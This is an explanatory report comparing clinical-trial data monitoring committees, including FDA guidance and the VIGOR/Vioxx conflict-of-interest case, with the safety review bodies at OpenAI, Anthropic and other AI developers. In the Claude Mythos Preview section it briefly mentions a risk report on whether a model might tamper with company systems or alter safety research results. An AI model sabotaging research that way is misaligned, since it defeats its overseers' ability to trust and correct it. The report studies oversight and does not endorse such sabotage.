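# Safety review bodies inside frontier AI developers compared with data monitoring committees in clinical trials

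## What a data monitoring committee does in a clinical trial

A data monitoring committee (DMC), also called a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of outside experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is still running and advise the company or institution behind it whether to continue, change or stop. Clinical trials have used such committees since the 1960s. Companies that train frontier AI models ("developers" from here on) similarly need someone to judge the results of tests for dangerous abilities before they train a model further or release it. Several developers give that task to a review body, which may be an internal committee, board or officer. Whether these bodies resemble DMCs, and what they could borrow from them, depends on the details of how each works, which people who run trials have had much longer to develop.

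A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published set of those rules, which links evaluation results to safeguards and decisions. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

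### Trials, blinding and interim results

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to groups, called arms. One arm receives the treatment under study and another receives something else, often a placebo (an inactive imitation). Because chance determines the groups, a large enough difference in how they fare is evidence that the treatment caused it. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that neither the participants nor the doctors treating them know who is in which arm, so their hopes cannot influence the care or the reporting of symptoms. The sponsor is the company or institution that pays for the trial and is responsible for it, often the manufacturer in a drug trial.

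Trial results come in over months or years, and someone has to review them before the trial is complete, which is called an interim analysis. This review needs unblinded results, which show which treatment each group received, because some harms can't be detected without them. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for sponsors, gives the example of a diabetes drug trial. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people anyway, so a doctor can't attribute any single heart attack to the drug. Only comparing the number of heart attacks in each treatment group can reveal a problem.

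In a hypothetical trial with two equal arms, 40 heart attacks have occurred, 28 on the drug and 12 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on the heart, the chance of a split at least that bad for the drug would be less than one in a hundred. A doctor at one hospital who has seen two of the 40 would not notice the imbalance. But trials record many kinds of adverse event, and comparing 50 unrelated kinds between the arms gives about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one imbalance that unlikely, even if the drug is harmless. FDA therefore wants DMC members to be alert to false alarms. The results need interpretation, which raises the question of who should do it.

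### Why the sponsor should not interpret it alone

A sponsor that has spent years developing a drug has a financial reason to attribute an imbalance of 28 against 12 to chance. The first advantage FDA lists for an independent DMC is that it keeps the sponsor's interests from unduly influencing the review.

Even a perfectly honest sponsor can bias a trial if it sees the interim results. Long trials often need changes midway because a rival drug wins approval, another trial reports its results, or enrolment lags. The sponsor may then want to change an endpoint (an outcome the trial measures to judge the treatment). It can do so purely on the merits if it has not seen the interim results, but not if it knows that the drug is doing well on one endpoint and badly on another, and no outsider could tell afterwards how much that knowledge influenced the choice. FDA describes the resulting bias as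 "unavoidable, but unmeasurable". Even a well-meaning employee who keeps the results secret may give something away by a facial expression, and an investigator (a doctor who enrols and treats participants) who hears of an early trend may start recruiting different patients. A sponsor that stays blinded may also avoid trouble under securities law.

A data monitoring committee (DMC) judges a trial's unblinded results so that the people running the trial do not have to see them. Keeping the results from them matters because knowledge of early results could spoil later ones. Testing an AI model may not carry exactly the same risk, which is important when comparing DMCs with safety review bodies at AI developers.

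### From the Greenberg report to industry trials

The idea of a data monitoring committee came out of publicly funded heart research. The US National Heart Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began its first multicentre randomised trials in 1951, on rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a history of the institute's trial methods, the modern era of such trials began with its Coronary Drug Project in the 1960s. These trials needed an agreed organisational structure, and an outside advisory group set one out in 1967 in what became known as the Greenberg report.

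FDA credits that group with introducing the concept of a formal committee to review the accumulating data, although some trials had used DMCs since at least the early 1960s. The group reasoned that somebody had to watch the interim data to keep participants safe, and that outside experts would be objective, while people closely involved in designing and running the trial might not be fully so. FDA retold this history in stronger terms in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the 2006 guidance, writing that insiders "could not be expected" to be fully objective and should not see unblinded data at all.

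For decades DMCs belonged mainly to large trials that government agencies paid for, in which the outcome was death or serious illness. Industry came later. In 2006 FDA could still write that few industry trials had used a DMC "until relatively recently". It gave several causes for the change:

- Companies were running more trials with death or major illness as an endpoint.
- They were running more of them jointly with government agencies, whose policies often required a DMC.
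- Scientists had become more aware of how faulty conduct and analysis could bias a trial's results, especially when a trial might stop early for apparent success.
- Ethics boards were asking who was watching over patients in trials spread across many sites.

The 2024 draft dates the growth to the 1990s and attributes it partly to better statistical methods for looking at results repeatedly without inflating the rate of false positives, and to planned interim analyses becoming common in industry trials. The FDA reports that since 2006 sponsors have also begun to use DMCs in trials of modest size, in rare diseases and in some early-phase trials, and that some appoint a single DMC to oversee a drug's whole development programme.

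### Who does what

A DMC is one of several groups around a trial, and most of the others never see results by arm. The usual arrangement, as FDA describes it across the two documents, is this:

| Party | Task | What it sees while the trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Takes responsibility for the trial, usually appoints the DMC, decides what to do with its advice | Pooled data from all arms together |
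| Steering committee (optional) | Oversees design and conduct on the sponsor's behalf, usually with sponsor representatives among its members | Pooled data |
| Investigators | Enrol and treat participants, report adverse events | Their own patients, in a blinded trial without knowing the arm |
| Endpoint adjudication committee (optional) | Decides whether a reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition | Individual cases, with the arm hidden |
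| Institutional review board | Judges whether the risks to participants are acceptable, before and during the trial | Generally blinded data only |
| Independent statistical group | Prepares the unblinded reports and presents them to the DMC | Results by arm |
| DMC | Reviews those reports and recommends continuing, changing or stopping | Results by arm |

The independent statistical group consists of statisticians outside the team running the trial. They are not members of the DMC, which has its own voting statistician. The DMC does not normally review every adverse event report; that remains the sponsor's duty. In the 2024 draft, FDA also advises that the DMC should not adjudicate endpoints, because its members have access to unblinded data, and that it should have no role in redesigning the trial after seeing that data.

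A DMC may have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. If a trial has unusually high risks, the committee may also include a medical ethicist. Some committees include a person who has the disease or a close relative of someone who does. The sponsor generally chooses and pays the members, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

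The committee works under a written charter that covers its members, powers, meetings, access and reporting. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft the charter, with the other's agreement. FDA wants every member to have agreed to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first participant enrols. Like a trial's analysis plan, the charter is settled in advance so that the data cannot influence its rules.

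### One meeting, step by step

Ideally the DMC meets once before the trial begins. Members review the protocol (the trial's written plan) and agree with the sponsor on how often to meet, what the reports will look like, how many members make a quorum and how to approach early stopping. How often they meet after that depends on how fast participants enrol and how risky the treatments seem. Once a year is enough for some trials. The 40 heart attacks in the diabetes trial, for example, might come before the committee at one of these yearly reviews.

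The independent statistical group prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers enrolment, dropouts, ineligible participants and late data for all arms combined. The closed part gives the outcomes by arm. Its tables commonly use labels such as "Group A" and "Group B" in case someone loses a copy, and the statisticians send committee members the key separately.

FDA recommends that a DMC know which group received the drug, although some people have argued that withholding this would keep the committee objective. FDA recommends this partly because the same difference in outcomes can call for different decisions, depending on which group did worse. Twenty-eight heart attacks on the drug against 12 on placebo might be reason enough to stop the trial. The reverse result would be weaker grounds for stopping early and declaring that the drug prevents heart attacks. Members who did not know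 which group was which could not tell these cases apart. Also, where a side effect would reveal the drug, the statisticians would have to label the groups differently in the safety and effectiveness tables. Members could then no longer weigh harm against benefit, which FDA regards as their most critical responsibility.

The sponsor's representatives attend the open session, often with investigators and steering committee members, and sometimes with FDA staff. They discuss the open report with the DMC, but not outcomes by arm. They know the trial best and can raise problems that the DMC would not find in a table. The sponsor can also report outside news, such as a safety concern in a trial of a related drug.

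In the closed session, only the DMC members and the statistician who prepared the report remain, and the members now see 28 against 12. They have to decide whether the difference is likely to be chance, whether one subgroup of patients accounts for most of it, and whether the drug does enough good to justify the risk. To judge that last point, they need results on effectiveness as well as safety. They can also ask the statistician for unplanned analyses. Statistical limits agreed in advance guide them on whether to stop the trial early because the drug works, but don't oblige them to stop.

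Some sponsors keep a representative in the closed session. FDA warns of the risks and recommends that the members then be able to hold an executive session with nobody else in the room.

The DMC most often recommends that the trial continue unchanged, and its report to the sponsor can then be a single sentence saying so. It can also recommend stopping the trial, suspending enrolment until some uncertainty is resolved, or making smaller changes. In the diabetes trial, the DMC might propose excluding people at high risk of a heart attack, lowering the dose, or telling participants about the new risk through a revised consent form.

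FDA suggests that the DMC put its recommendation in writing and also explain it in conversation, giving clear reasons but only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The trial may well continue, and each figure disclosed partly unblinds the sponsor. For the same reason, the DMC keeps separate minutes of the closed session and generally does not circulate them until the trial ends.

**The sponsor's decision.** The sponsor, or a steering committee acting for it, then accepts or rejects the advice. In almost all cases, the sponsor can legally reject it. Even if it does, US rules require the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the DMC's finding to FDA if that finding suggests that the drug is causing serious and unexpected harm.

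### What the law requires

Nearly all of this is advice, because FDA's guidance documents do not bind sponsors, and "should" in them means that something is recommended. FDA lists the 2006 guidance as final, so it is the current US guidance on DMCs. As of July 2026, FDA still described the 2024 draft as "not final nor is it in effect at this time", so the draft's firmer wording shows where the agency is heading but has no official standing yet.

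US regulations require every sponsor to monitor its trial, but they require a DMC in only one situation. An institutional review board may approve emergency research without informed consent from every participant, for instance when patients arrive unconscious. One condition, set out in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.24(a)(7)(iv), is that the sponsor establish an independent DMC. The requirement exists because participants in such a trial cannot protect themselves by refusing to take part and need someone to monitor it on their behalf.

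Elsewhere the sponsor decides whether to have a DMC. In 2006 FDA generally recommended one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or major illness, but noted that most clinical studies do not need one. The draft "strongly recommends" a DMC wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

The international standard for running trials is E6, the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules. The current revision, E6(R3), also leaves the sponsor to decide whether to have a DMC. In June 2026 ICH adopted a second annex to it. RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* describes the annex as mainly concerning trials that draw their data from a wider range of sources, such as decentralised trials.

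Funders can demand more than regulators do. NIH and the US Department of Veterans Affairs have required DMCs in certain trials they fund. Under a 1998 policy, NIH also requires a data and safety monitoring plan, which need not include a DMC, for every clinical trial it supports. *The National Institute of Nursing Research Policy for Data and Safety Monitoring* (2026) restates this requirement for one NIH institute. On November 2, 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would extend the requirement to all the clinical research it supports, with the amount of oversight depending on the risk. Almost two-thirds of that research consists of studies other than trials, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. NIH is taking comments on the draft until January 6, 2027.

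## The review bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

A clinical trial normally has one DMC, with much the same job in every trial. AI developers have no standard body of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic each spread the work over several bodies, and four of them are easy to confuse:

- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a group of staff. It reads the test reports on a model and recommends what management should do.
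- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of directors. It oversees management's safety decisions.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a single executive, who approves decisions about models.
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of outsiders who elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. It does not ordinarily rule on particular models.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group plays the role closest to that of a data monitoring committee. It interprets reports that others prepare and advises the decision-maker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the decision-makers, so the nearest counterpart in a trial is an official of the sponsor. Trials don't usually have a counterpart to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

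### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The group's rules are in Appendix B of the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It still refers readers to Appendix B for the details of how releases are approved.

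OpenAI's chief executive or a designee appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members are leaders from different parts of the company and serve for one year. The chief executive may reappoint some of them to balance experience with fresh views. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that post to rotate. The framework doesn't include the members' names or how many there are.

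OpenAI's chief executive therefore both appoints the group and receives its advice. A trial's sponsor usually does the same for its DMC, but must choose members from outside the company, while OpenAI's chief executive chooses among colleagues.

The SAG also has a wider job than a DMC. It and the head of OpenAI's safety organisation oversee both the design and the application of the Preparedness Framework. The SAG approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm (which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also reviews proposed changes to the framework and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The same people thus help write the rules and judge models by them. FDA's 2024 draft, by contrast, would keep a DMC that has seen unblinded data out of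 any redesign of the trial.

### The Safety and Security Committee and the October 2025 agreement

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 to make recommendations on safety and security. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's practices. As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

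At that time OpenAI's business was still a subsidiary of a nonprofit. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, had been examining the reorganisation plan, and he and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding before it went ahead. Under the memorandum, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require the company to halt a release.

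The SSC therefore belongs to a different legal entity from the one that builds and sells the models. As with board committees generally, the board appoints the SSC's members from among its own directors. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks lists the current members or sets their terms.

Appendix B predates the agreement and describes a looser arrangement, in which the SSC is entitled to see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from management, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects the new structure. OpenAI must present any material change in that document to the SSC "of the board of directors of the OpenAI Foundation".

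A second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees European compliance. This subsidiary provides the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for following the code of practice there. OpenAI assigns oversight of the most serious risks "for EU purposes" to the subsidiary's directors, and material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to them as well as to the SSC.

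### From test result to release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help people make biological weapons. Before release, staff run automated tests. For each test, they have already set a score, called an indicative threshold, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. These scores guide the judgment but don't decide it, like a DMC's limits for early stopping. Staff put the results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG.

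The model in this example scores above the line. The SAG can then take one of two courses:

- It can conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold. For biological weapons, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds ("High") is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- It can ask for a deeper investigation first, such as a laboratory study, tests by human experts or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

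Had the scores stayed below the line, the SAG could have concluded that the model was under the threshold and recommended no further action.

If the SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it considers a second report, the Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG may also seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. It then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

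The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Management can decide without the SAG's participation. The SSC can review management's decisions. If a danger develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair then coordinates an immediate response with management.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach "Critical", the higher of the two thresholds, whether or not it plans to release them. The SAG may therefore have to judge a model well before anyone outside the company could use it.

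OpenAI o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, went through an earlier form of this process in September 2024. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, the company rated the preview version "medium" on a four-level scale, which allowed its release. OpenAI reported that the SSC had reviewed the criteria for launching o1 and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board also helped review the safety assessment.

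For at least one major model, then, the directors saw both the evidence and the standard for judging it. This is good evidence that the later stages of the chain operated, but it comes from OpenAI, whose announcement omits what the directors asked and whether they wanted anything changed. The announcement also predates the current version of Appendix B and the move to the nonprofit. OpenAI committed to keep briefing the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases.

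### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the central role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, defines the RSO as "a designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since.

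Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024. The current policy does not name the RSO or specify who designates one and for how long.

The RSO has duties that a trial would divide among different parties. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, decides how to interpret the policy, and oversees its implementation, including whether the work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports that the company may have broken it. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

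Some of these judgments are hard to reduce to a test score. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a capability threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A DMC also makes such judgments, but it has a control group for comparison and several members to discuss them.

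The policy sets out the chain most fully for Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The steps are:

1. Specialists on Anthropic's staff assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
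4. They then share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the LTBT.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision after the executives have made it. But they must first approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already coming from other developers.

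Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a new model does not automatically get its own. Each model's evaluations appear in its system card, which the company publishes with the release. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish an analysis of that model.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, studied the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They suggested that Anthropic could, with relatively little burden, require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Version 3.4 contains no such general rule.

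### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) influences Anthropic mostly by choosing directors. It holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove certain board members. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

One of the five seats was empty in late October 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the four trustees were:

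- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, the newest member

The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

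Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and each serves for one year. Neither management nor shareholders elect them, unlike the members of the SAG or most DMCs. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Bernanke joined. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, which contains the full rules, and the Swiss business magazine Bilanz called the trust opaque in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

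The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of October 7. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Yasmin Razavi held the preferred shareholders' seat.

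The vacancy left the board with the trust's three directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust had the right to a majority of the board but was not fully using it.

The trust would keep its majority on Anthropic's board after the planned sale of shares to the public. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, most directors are Class T directors, whom the trust chooses. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Together, the trust and the founders could therefore choose the whole board.

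Besides electing directors, the LTBT has a limited role in the safety process. Anthropic must brief it regularly on model training, evaluations and risk analyses, and consult it when the board changes the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also gave the trust the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers give the trust better access to the evidence, but a trustee who worries about one model would normally still have to act through an outside reviewer, through advice or through the directors.

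### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it described the model as its most capable. The company tested the model under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and separately for cybersecurity skills and signs of misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. According to a third-party set of notes, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, evaluations come first, followed by staff feedback and then a determination by the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

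Anthropic also wrote a risk report on the danger that the model might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It cut some passages from the public version. An internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees could read the cut passages, and Anthropic planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It asked all of these readers whether the cuts were appropriate.

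The company decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to the same third-party notes, it did so because of the risk of cyberattacks, not because the Responsible Scaling Policy required it. That fits the policy's text, which contains thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The most consequential decision about the model therefore fell outside the chain that the policy describes. The notes are secondary evidence and do not show who at Anthropic made the decision or whether the RSO took part.

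Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The people who make the final release decision can therefore choose who gets a model and with what protections, much as a sponsor can keep a trial open but exclude the patients at greatest risk.

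Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review that takes place before a model is used inside the company, ahead of any release. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Trial committees have had no equivalent of this second review.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund. Four of the largest developers published or updated theirs in 2025, with much less detail about who reviews the evidence.

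Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 comes closest to describing standing committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, corporate governance bodies review and approve the response plan. The framework gives three examples of these bodies: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council on trust and safety compliance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025.

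Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the capability assessment with a recommendation on deployment. Meta's Frontier AI Framework from the same month leaves the judgment to senior decision-makers, who draw on work by internal and external experts. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks.

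None of these four documents lists everyone who judges the evidence or gives the length of their terms. An outsider can learn from the documents roughly which part of the company makes a decision, but cannot check whether a particular reviewer had a conflict of interest.

### Members, appointment and advice

The table includes a DMC for comparison. "Not specified" refers to the frameworks discussed above.

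| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Who receives its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC in a clinical trial | Outside doctors and at least one biostatistician | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor, or a steering committee acting for it |
| SAG, OpenAI | Company leaders, for one-year terms | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee |
| SSC, OpenAI Foundation | Directors of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board; it can also give instructions to the company |
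| RSO, Anthropic | One member of staff | Not specified | Decides with the chief executive; both inform the board and the LTBT |
| LTBT, Anthropic | Five seats for outside trustees, with one-year terms | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Anthropic's board and management |
| Safety councils, Google DeepMind and Google | No full list | Not specified | The councils approve response plans themselves |
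| Executive officers, Microsoft | Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | The officers decide themselves |
| Senior decision-makers, Meta | Not specified | Not specified | The decision-makers decide themselves |
| Risk owners, xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

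## Whether the reviewers are independent of the company

FDA, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe a review body as independent. FDA applies the word to data monitoring committees (DMCs), OpenAI to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). They mean different things by it, because independence has at least five parts:

- Employment: whether the reviewer works for the company whose product is under review
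- Money: whether the reviewer gains or loses by the decision, for example through stock, fees or trade with the company
- Appointment and removal: who chooses the reviewer and who can end the appointment
- Personal ties: whether the reviewer is close to the people whose work is under review
- Commitment to the result: whether the reviewer has already staked effort or reputation on one answer

A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. A professor who has argued for twenty years that a drug works may own no stock in the manufacturer but still find it hard to vote to stop the trial. A retired employee who kept some shares may have no opinion of the drug but would lose money if the trial failed.

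### The rules for trial committees

FDA's firmest recommendation, made in 2006, is that committee members generally have no ongoing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor apart from the fee they receive for serving. A consulting contract with the sponsor would go against this recommendation. FDA also considers the most obvious conflict to be a financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect, such as a large holding of the sponsor's stock. It sets no dollar limit, so the sponsor has to decide when a holding is too large.

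In the 2024 draft, FDA extends the rule to payments from direct competitors, meaning companies that sponsor trials of a rival product. Such payments could bias a member against the drug on trial, since someone who advises a rival might be too quick to see harm in it. FDA's only request about rivals in its 2006 guidance was that sponsors identify and disclose any service by members on DMCs for competing products.

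The rule against ongoing financial relationships with the sponsor also excludes its employees. Committee members should have no part in designing or running the trial either, which excludes the doctors who enrol its patients, even if the sponsor does not employ them.

FDA treats commitment to a result as an "intellectual" conflict of interest, because people known for strong views on a treatment may not be able to review the data objectively. It wrote in 2006 that such people might not be the best choice, and in the draft it calls them "usually not appropriate". FDA gives less detail on personal ties. It recommends that sponsors avoid anyone whose relationship with an investigator or a sponsor's employee is reasonably likely to affect their objectivity.

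The rules are weakest on appointment. Because the sponsor usually picks and pays the members, FDA accepts that DMCs are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor" and treats independence as a matter of degree. It relies mostly on procedure to limit the sponsor's influence. A sponsor should exclude people with serious conflicts and tell all the members about any lesser ones. Under the 2024 draft, the charter should also give the criteria for choosing members and a procedure for removing them. A sponsor that followed the draft could still remove a difficult member, but would have to tell FDA about the change and the reason for it.

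### The monitoring board of the VIGOR trial

These rules came after VIGOR, a trial that compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 amid growing evidence that it increased the risk of heart attacks. The US public radio network NPR (2006) reported on June 8 that members of VIGOR's monitoring board might have had conflicts of interest. A blog post later that month, *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), quotes the report at length.

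Merck appointed Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, to head the five-member board in 1999. According to NPR, Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair.

The gap in adverse events between patients on Vioxx and those on naproxen widened during the trial. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company offered to analyse the heart problems reported up to a cut-off one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. Because of this cut-off, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients out of its article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which made the drug look safer than it was.

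Soon after agreeing to the plan, Weinblatt signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. By then the monitoring board had held its last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking the drugs. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the board. After NPR obtained Merck documents showing otherwise, he found that he had given talks for the company's speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.

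Weinblatt replied that he had exercised independent medical judgment throughout, and that the advisory contract was no conflict because the board had finished its work. The board also defended its decision by saying that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, since the trial had no placebo group. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University, one of several experts who told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial early, said there was no good evidence that naproxen prevented heart attacks.

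The case does not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A board with no ties to Merck would have faced the same ambiguous comparison, and Weinblatt did press the company for an analysis it wanted to postpone. But his advisory contract, worth up to $60,000, was a larger temptation than his stock. If stopping the trial had cut Merck's share price by 10%, he and his wife would have lost $7,300 on their shares.

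FDA's rule would have applied more clearly to the smaller sum than to the larger one. It covers "ongoing" financial relationships, and a contract signed after a member's last meeting does not clearly count as one. A member who hopes for such a contract can have a reason to please the sponsor without breaking any rule.

A single board is weak evidence of whether ties to a company change votes, but a larger committee later voted on the same drug. In 2005 an FDA advisory panel, which is a public committee and not a DMC, considered whether Vioxx could return to the market. According to a *New York Times* analysis discussed in CJR, a magazine about journalism, the ten panel members with ties to drug companies voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx. The others voted 14 to 8 against it, so without those ten members the panel would have voted against its return.

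If ties were unrelated to votes, a split that favourable to Vioxx among the ten members with ties would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred panels. The companies may have influenced these members, or they may have hired people who already thought well of such drugs. The two explanations call for different remedies, since selling stock would not change a sincere opinion, but under either one the choice of members decided the result.

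### Reviewers on the payroll

The table applies the five parts to a DMC member under FDA's rules and to the main reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic. These reviewers are the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the directors on the SSC and the trustees of the LTBT.

| Reviewer | Employment | Money | Chosen by | Personal ties | Commitment to the result |
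|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC member | Outside the sponsor | Fee for serving, no other ongoing tie to the sponsor | Usually the sponsor | Sponsor should avoid people close to its staff | No other role in the trial, no strong views on the treatment |
| SAG member | OpenAI | Salary, probably stock | Chief executive or a designee | Judges colleagues' work | Helps write the rules and works for the company that wants the release |
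| RSO | Anthropic | Salary, and a founder's stake if Jared Kaplan still holds the post | Not specified | Decides with the chief executive | Runs the policy and approves models under it |
| SSC member | Outside director | Varies; one of the 2024 members runs a company that buys from OpenAI | Nonprofit's board | All but the chair also sit on the company's board | Legal duty to consider only OpenAI's mission |
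| LTBT trustee | Outside Anthropic | No direct holding of Anthropic stock | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | One trustee left for a post at Anthropic | The trust has the same stated purpose as the company |

Under FDA's rules, neither the RSO nor any member of the SAG could serve on a DMC. They work for the company, and the SAG's members depend on the chief executive for reappointment. They also judge the work of people they see every day. Any internal review has these features. A trial sponsor's own safety staff would also be ineligible, which is why trials don't rely on them alone.

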